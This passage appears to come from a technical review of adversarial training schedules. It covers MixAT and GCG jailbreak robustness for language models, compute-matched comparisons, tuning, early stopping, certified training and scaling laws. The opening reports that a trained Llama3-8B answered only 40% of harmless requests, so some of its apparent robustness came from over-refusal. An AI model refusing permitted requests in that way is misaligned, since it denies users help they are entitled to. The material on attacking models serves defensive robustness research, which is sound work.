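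Results vary more on other models. At least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests for Qwen2.5-32B, 25.0% for Llama3-8B and 52.5% for Mistral-7B, so the paper's general claim of under 20% does not hold for the last two. MixAT can also make a model much less useful. After training, Llama3-8B answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 5.6. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from refusing too readily. Zephyr-7B's 74.0% on harmless requests is also uncertain, because the rate ranged from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training seeds.

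### When to use the most expensive attacks

MixAT also has a version that uses GCG in 10% of the harmful batches. It lowered the share of requests with a successful attack from 15.0% to 7.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 15.0% on Llama3-8B. But training Zephyr-7B took 16 hours on one H200 card instead of about two, even though the GCG search was limited to 100 steps, compared with 500 in testing.

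The program spreads these batches at random over the whole run. Putting the same number of them at the end, as AdvXL does with its stronger attacks, would take about as much compute and would show whether their timing matters. A fair comparison would also include ordinary MixAT trained for eight times as long, a run missing from the paper.

Preparing all the attacks in advance saves time but makes training less effective. Building every adversarial example against the original model raised the attack success rate from 15.0% to 25.0% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 55.0% on Llama3-8B. Zhan and colleagues found that using image attacks five updates old did little harm to training, but attacks that never change evidently become too weak as the model learns.

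### Changing the attack as the model learns

MixAT keeps its proportions and its perturbation limit constant. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) instead changes how much each adversarial example counts during training. Its method, WARDEN, replaces the average loss with an objective of the form

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(L/\lambda)\big]$$

An example's weight is then proportional to exp(L/λ), where L is its loss, so training concentrates on the attacks the model currently handles worst. With λ = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 2 get 27% and 73% of the weight. With λ = 10, they get 48% and 52%. The paper claims substantially lower attack success rates with about as much computation as continuous training and MixAT. The method resembles the image methods that set a separate radius for each example, but it adjusts each example's influence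 on the update instead.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) extends mixed training to models that rank search results or grade other models' answers. It combines several adversarial training methods and tests whether the robustness carries over to attacks that each method did not target.

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the 2018 curriculum. An attacker model edits images to mislead a language model that accepts images, and both models improve over repeated rounds. The attacker began with examples of added objects but also learned to make other kinds of edits. Performance tended to rise with each round, and the gains generally exceeded those from fine-tuning on clean data. That comparison supports training on the edited images, but showing that the changing attacks help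 would require a baseline trained on the same number of edited images from a fixed attacker.

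## How to compare schedules at equal cost

Most of the schedules described so far, including AdvXL and Amata, lack a constant-strength baseline with the same compute. A comparison without this gap could follow this protocol:

1. Set a compute budget that covers attack steps, gradient penalties and validation attacks.
2. Give every method the same network, data, augmentation and number of tuning trials.
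3. Fit the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run.
4. Choose checkpoints with validation images, never with test images.
5. Add constant-strength runs at the same average cost, and runs with the schedule's stages reversed and shuffled.
6. Test with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for the model, at several radii and over several random seeds.
7. Repeat the comparison at a smaller and a larger budget.

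### Units of cost

Comparing schedules at equal epochs favours strong attacks because they use more computation per epoch. Training for 60 epochs takes 480 passes per example with PGD-7 but only 180 with PGD-2. Counting epochs rather than passes can even reverse a ranking. In tests by Wong and colleagues, PGD-7 reached about the same robust accuracy as random-start FGSM in fewer epochs, but it needed more than twice as many passes.

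Passes have a smaller flaw, which is that they treat an attack step and a weight update as equal work. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, instead. A weight update on clean images takes about as many as three forward runs, and an attack step takes about as many as two. Their version of TRADES, with ten attack steps, breaks down as follows:

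- 20 forward runs' worth of computation for the attack steps
- 1 for the clean output that the attack compares against
- 2 for the clean and adversarial outputs in the loss
- 4 for the backward pass through both

The total for TRADES is 27 forward runs, nine times as much as clean training, whereas the pass count gives twelve times as much. For ordinary PGD-K training, the same reasoning gives 2K + 3 forward runs, which equals 1 + 2K/3 clean passes. By this measure, 24 epochs of PGD-7 take 136 clean passes and 60 epochs of PGD-2 take 140. The order reverses under the ordinary pass count, which gives 192 for PGD-7 and 180 for PGD-2.

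A constant-strength control with the same number of epochs and the same average K as a schedule matches it under both measures, so there is no need to choose between them.

Measured time includes work that the other units leave out. In tests by Wang and colleagues, who proposed the three-epoch cycle, the gradient penalty made the single-step method GradAlign slower than PGD-2. Time also depends on the hardware and the code. Attacking six batches at once, as Zhan and colleagues propose, would in theory cut the time ratio between PGD-10 and N-FGSM from 5.5 to about 2.3 without reducing the number of passes. Passes or FLOPs are therefore better for setting the budget, and reporting time as well shows any work they leave out.

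Published compute figures usually leave out tuning. Yu and colleagues picked their best result from 19 settings, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tried 15 thresholds. At 180 passes per run, 15 trials take 2,700 passes, while a baseline trained once takes 180. Extra trials also make a lucky best result more likely. If repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 15 equally good runs will score about 0.9 points above their average. Several reported gains from schedules are smaller than that. Giving each method the same number of trials removes this advantage, and retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds gives an estimate that isn't inflated by picking the best run.

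### A budget of 180 passes

Suppose each run may use 180 passes per training example on CIFAR-10. The training set has 50,000 images, of which 1,000 go to validation, and each batch contains 128 images. The table compares four constant attacks with a schedule that uses FGSM first and PGD-7 later:

| Run | Epochs | Passes | FLOPs, in clean passes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90 | 180 | 150 | 34,500 |
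| PGD-2 | 60 | 180 | 140 | 23,000 |
| PGD-3 | 45 | 180 | 135 | 17,200 |
| FGSM for 30 epochs, then PGD-7 for 15 | 45 | 180 | 135 | 17,200 |
| PGD-7 | 22.5 | 180 | 127.5 | 8,600 |

PGD-3 is the natural control for the schedule because both average three attack steps over 45 epochs. The three-epoch cycle with K = 5 also fits the budget if it runs for 60 epochs. It averages two attack steps per epoch, so it matches PGD-2 in both FLOPs and passes.

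With equal compute, FGSM gets four times as many weight updates as PGD-7, so one learning-rate schedule cannot suit both. If the learning rate were cut after epochs 60, 120 and 160, as Wang and colleagues did, the 90-epoch FGSM run would get one cut, the PGD-2 run would end just as the first cut was due, and the PGD-7 run would end long before it. Robust accuracy usually peaks soon after the first cut, so two of the three runs would miss their best results for a reason unrelated to the attack. Placing the cuts at fixed fractions of each run, such as 80% and 95%, avoids this.

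The size of the learning rate needs adjusting too. Pang and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512 for a WideResNet-34-10 without changing the number of epochs, which left a quarter of the updates. With the learning rate unchanged, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Quadrupling the rate brought it back to 55.49%. Larger batches also make each update less noisy, so the match with the PGD-7 run is inexact, but the six-point drop shows how much a poorly chosen rate can reduce accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar dependence in much longer runs and settled on a rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million training images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million.

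The shape of the learning-rate schedule also affects the result. In 200-epoch runs by Rice and colleagues, every schedule that lowered the learning rate smoothly reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the one that cut it suddenly. Shorter runs may differ, since Wong and colleagues got good results with a learning rate that rises and then falls steadily. A fair comparison would test each method with both shapes.

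### How much early stopping achieved alone

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy for TRADES under PGD-20, almost ten points higher than standard PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that a well-chosen checkpoint from standard PGD training removes this lead. Their early-stopped PGD model, a WideResNet, reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack. Under their own slightly stronger version, it reached 56.8%, compared with 55.0% for the published TRADES model.

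The TRADES result depended on early stopping. The original code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, close to the 48.6% of a fully trained PGD model. The earlier comparison was therefore between early-stopped TRADES and a baseline that had trained for too long.

Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping matches the gains of virtually all recent improvements, although their detailed comparison covers only TRADES. Later results from Pang and colleagues suggest that TRADES keeps a small lead over PGD training. With early stopping and the same weight decay for both methods, TRADES reached 53.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training reached 52.2%. TRADES was also two points less accurate on clean examples, so part of its lead may reflect a different balance between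 clean and robust accuracy.

The benefit of early stopping varies with the dataset. These are robust accuracies for PGD training, at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last five epochs:

| Dataset | Radius | Best checkpoint | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

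A schedule could beat a baseline tested at its last epoch by several points just by spending less time on strong attacks. Reporting the best and last checkpoints for every method would reveal this.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy lets the test set influence the model. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used robust accuracy on them to decide when to stop training a PreAct ResNet-18. The model reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test result. The difference was small in this case, but it could be larger when accuracy swings from epoch to epoch. When they added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels, the best checkpoint reached 59.8% and the last five epochs averaged 52.9%, mainly because of such swings. Accuracy might swing as much under schedules that change the attack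 every epoch, and choosing their best epoch on the test set would exaggerate their benefit.

Validation attacks use compute too. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch would add about 18 passes per training example to the 90-epoch FGSM run, but fewer than five to the PGD-7 run, which has fewer epochs. Twenty evenly spaced checks would add about four passes per training example to any run and give every method the same number of chances to select a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

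### Settings that can outweigh a schedule

Pang and colleagues compared the training settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found little agreement. Even the schedules covered here used different values of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. It was 0.0005 for the 2018 curriculum, 0.0001 for dynamic adversarial training and 0.0002 for friendly adversarial training. Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time in PGD training on CIFAR-10:

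| Change | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.87% → 86.07% | 46.43% → 52.19% |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD with momentum | ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 83.20% | 48.51% → 44.04% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% → 86.09% | 52.19% → 53.00% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% → 86.60% | 52.19% → 52.70% |
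| Running averages in batch normalisation during attacks | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% → 87.38% | 52.19% → 51.93% |
| Learning-rate warm-up over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | 82.52% → 82.45% | 48.51% → 48.26% |

SGD with momentum is the usual method for updating the weights. Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, the function most image networks apply to their intermediate values.

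Weight decay alone changed robustness by 5.8 points, more than the gains reported for most schedules. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't reveal the problem. The difference might arise because a model with low weight decay overfits sooner. Pang and colleagues tested this by cutting the learning rate before overfitting began, and higher weight decay still produced the more robust model.

Weight decay can also reverse a ranking. TRADES with its original weight decay of 0.0002 reached 50.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD with 0.0005 reached 52.2%. When both used 0.0005, TRADES was ahead by 1.6 points.

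Using the same weight decay for every method does not make the comparison fair, because methods respond to it differently. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved PGD by 3.5 points, "free" training by 1.4 and random-start FGSM by 1.1, so PGD's lead over FGSM grew from 5.7 to 8.1 points. A lower value might even work better for short runs, since Pang and colleagues found that models with less weight decay learn faster at first. Each method needs its own search over weight decay and learning rate, with the same number of trials.

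These results come from CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to other datasets. The effects are still large enough to justify distrusting any comparison that copies baseline figures from earlier papers.

### Re-tuned baselines in certified training

Research on certified training has already gone through such a correction. Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change to an input could cause, instead of attacking the input, and trains the model to lower that bound. A separate program, called a verifier, then tries to prove for each test image that no permitted change fools the model. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

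Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, rebuilt the main methods in one code base. All of them raise ε from zero to its target in a warm-up phase, so the schedule is part of the shared setup. The oldest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), follows the range of possible values through each layer of the network. The table shows how far the best newer method was ahead of IBP in certified accuracy, first with figures from earlier papers and then after re-tuning:

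| Dataset and radius | Lead in earlier papers | Lead after re-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

The leads of about half a point shrank by 40% to 70%, while the two large leads mostly remained. Re-tuning improved IBP by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the old baseline was well below what the method could achieve.

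Mao and colleagues found that, besides tuning, another cause was mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. For example, some programs updated its statistics more than once before a weight update, so the clean and robust parts of the loss used different versions of the network. They note that only a close reading of the code reveals such errors. Mixed batches and attack schedules use batch normalisation in similarly complicated ways, so running all methods in one code base is safer than combining results from several.

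### Controls that isolate the schedule

Even a well-tuned comparison needs runs that differ from the schedule in one respect only. For the 45-epoch schedule with FGSM first and PGD-7 later, three controls use exactly the same number of passes:

| Control | What a tie with the schedule would suggest |
|---|---|
| PGD-3 throughout | Changing the attack strength brings no benefit |
| PGD-7 for 15 epochs, then FGSM for 30 | The order of the stages does not matter |
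| PGD-7 on a random third of batches, FGSM on the rest | Mixing attacks is enough, whatever the order |

Such controls have shown that the 2018 curriculum brought no gain without quantization, and that the order of the radii matters in fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe ablations of the three-epoch cycle that vary K and the type of clean image, but not the order of the stages.

Two things besides attack order could affect the result of the reversed run. First, the run ends with single-step training, so it could do worse simply because the model collapses. Using N-FGSM for the single-step epochs of every run would make this less likely. Second, reversal moves the strong attacks from a low learning rate to a high one. A second reversed run with its own tuned learning rate would help separate the effect of order from the effect of how attack strength and learning rate are paired.

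Other kinds of schedule need different constant controls. A run with 20 clean epochs and 20 epochs of PGD-7 averages 3.5 attack steps, so its control can alternate between PGD-3 and PGD-4 batches for 40 epochs. For friendly adversarial training, the researcher has to measure the average number of steps during training and match the constant run to it. That average should include any steps the software computes for images whose attacks have already stopped. A ramp in ε takes as many passes as a constant ε, but it should also be compared with a run at a smaller constant ε, because weaker perturbations alone can raise clean accuracy.

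The schedules being compared must also use the same augmentation and data. In tests by Rice and colleagues, adding mixup to PGD training raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 0.4 points, while adding the 500,000 extra images raised it by 6.5. Mixup may help more at the last epoch, where it can reduce overfitting, so a schedule that includes mixup should be compared with baselines that also include it.

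The comparison must use single-step and two-step baselines that have not collapsed. For the 180-pass budget, suitable baselines are N-FGSM or LIET for 90 epochs and PGD-2 for 60, with steps long enough to reach the boundary of the permitted region.

### Testing the finished models

AutoAttack is the minimum final test, because weaker attacks can miss a schedule's loss of robustness, as PGD-10 did with friendly adversarial training. Running it during tuning would take a lot of compute. For their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 PGD steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack with much less computation. A test like this is strong enough for choosing settings, and AutoAttack can be kept for the final models.

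After AutoAttack, the evaluation should include an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the model rounds its inputs, as the 2018 curriculum does, the attack has to account for the rounding. For other schedules, the evaluation can vary the attack's step size, loss and number of steps, and include attacks built against a different model. Much lower accuracy than under AutoAttack would suggest gradient masking.

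Testing at several radii, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, can reveal a model that has fitted one perturbation size, as Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed model had. Reporting the accuracy at each radius is more useful than reporting a single average, such as expected robustness, because readers can pick the radius that matters to them.

Results at larger radii need some caution because an attack can change what an image shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team, along with GPT-4, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that fooled the team's best model at 8/255 and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. No classifier should have to get such images right, and larger perturbations would probably produce more of them.

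Random seeds add further uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs and five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32 points. A one-point lead would then be fairly convincing, but not a half-point lead. Methods that sometimes collapse need more runs, and the results should include the collapsed runs.

Comparing models image by image also reduces noise. If two models each classify half of 10,000 test images correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.71 points. If they disagree on only 600 images, it is about 0.24 points. Mao and colleagues found that six certified models shared many of their mistakes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, all six failed on 452 images, whereas almost no images would have defeated all six if their mistakes were independent. Adversarially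 trained models may share mistakes too, but repeated training runs are still needed.

### The frontier of clean and robust accuracy

A schedule often raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, or the reverse, so one pair of accuracies is rarely enough to compare methods. Training each method at several radii gives a curve, or frontier, of the combinations it can reach. Suppose all models are tested at the same radius, and constant PGD gives 82% clean and 48% robust accuracy when trained at 8/255, and 86% and 45% when trained at 6/255. A schedule that reaches 84% and 47% is slightly better, because it lies half a point above the straight line between the two constant runs. At 84% and 46%, it would lie below the line, and a constant radius below 8/255 would probably do as well or better.

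The baseline's frontier should include improvements unrelated to the schedule. In the settings study, using running averages in batch normalisation during attacks raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3. A one-point gain in clean accuracy over a baseline without this change is therefore weak evidence for a schedule.

### Why one budget is not enough

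A schedule that wins at 180 passes may lose at 1,000. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how adversarial training changes with scale by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that depend partly on the quality of the images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With good images, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

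The previous record on CIFAR-10 was 70.7% under AutoAttack, set by a network with 267 million parameters. The formula led to a network with 79 million parameters that scored 71.6% when trained on more images with the same compute. A larger compute budget raised the score to 73.7%. The best network size therefore depends on the budget, so comparing methods at one fixed size and budget might only show which method suits that network.

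The study used ten attack steps in every run, so it provides no direct evidence about schedules. But the same kind of formula shows how a ranking could reverse. With the same number of passes, PGD-2 trains on 8/3 as many images as PGD-7. As an invented example, suppose b is 0.5 and PGD-2's weaker attack adds 0.05 to the final loss. If the data term is 0.40 for PGD-7, it is 0.40/√(8/3), or 0.245, for PGD-2, so PGD-2's total loss is lower by 0.105. With 16 times the budget, the data terms shrink to 0.10 and 0.061, and PGD-2's total loss is higher by 0.011 because its advantage in data is now smaller than the penalty for its weaker attack. Any method that saves compute by accepting a higher final loss would eventually fall behind in this way.

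The formula assumes that nearly every image is new. On the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, longer training repeats the same data, and robust overfitting can make a larger budget harmful. The budget should therefore be an upper limit, with runs free to stop early. Budgets of 60, 180 and 540 passes would cover a useful range, allowing up to 20, 60 and 180 epochs of PGD-2, or 7.5, 22.5 and 67.5 epochs of PGD-7.

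Schedules can also be compared by the compute each needs to reach a fixed result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for text classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models. It counts all the computation for training and attack search until GCG attacks succeed on at most 10% of inputs. The success rate must still be that low at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on unaltered text must stay within two points of its starting value. These conditions exclude brief dips and models that gain robustness by becoming much less accurate. Training with a weaker attack that tries random tokens never reached the target at any model size, so using less compute per step was no advantage.

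The training attack in that study follows a schedule, rising from 8 to 64 search iterations. To keep compute similar across sizes, the smallest model trains for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, so the attack strengthens much more abruptly for large models. Results could therefore differ between sizes partly because of the schedule. Training several model sizes at constant attack strength would help measure that effect.
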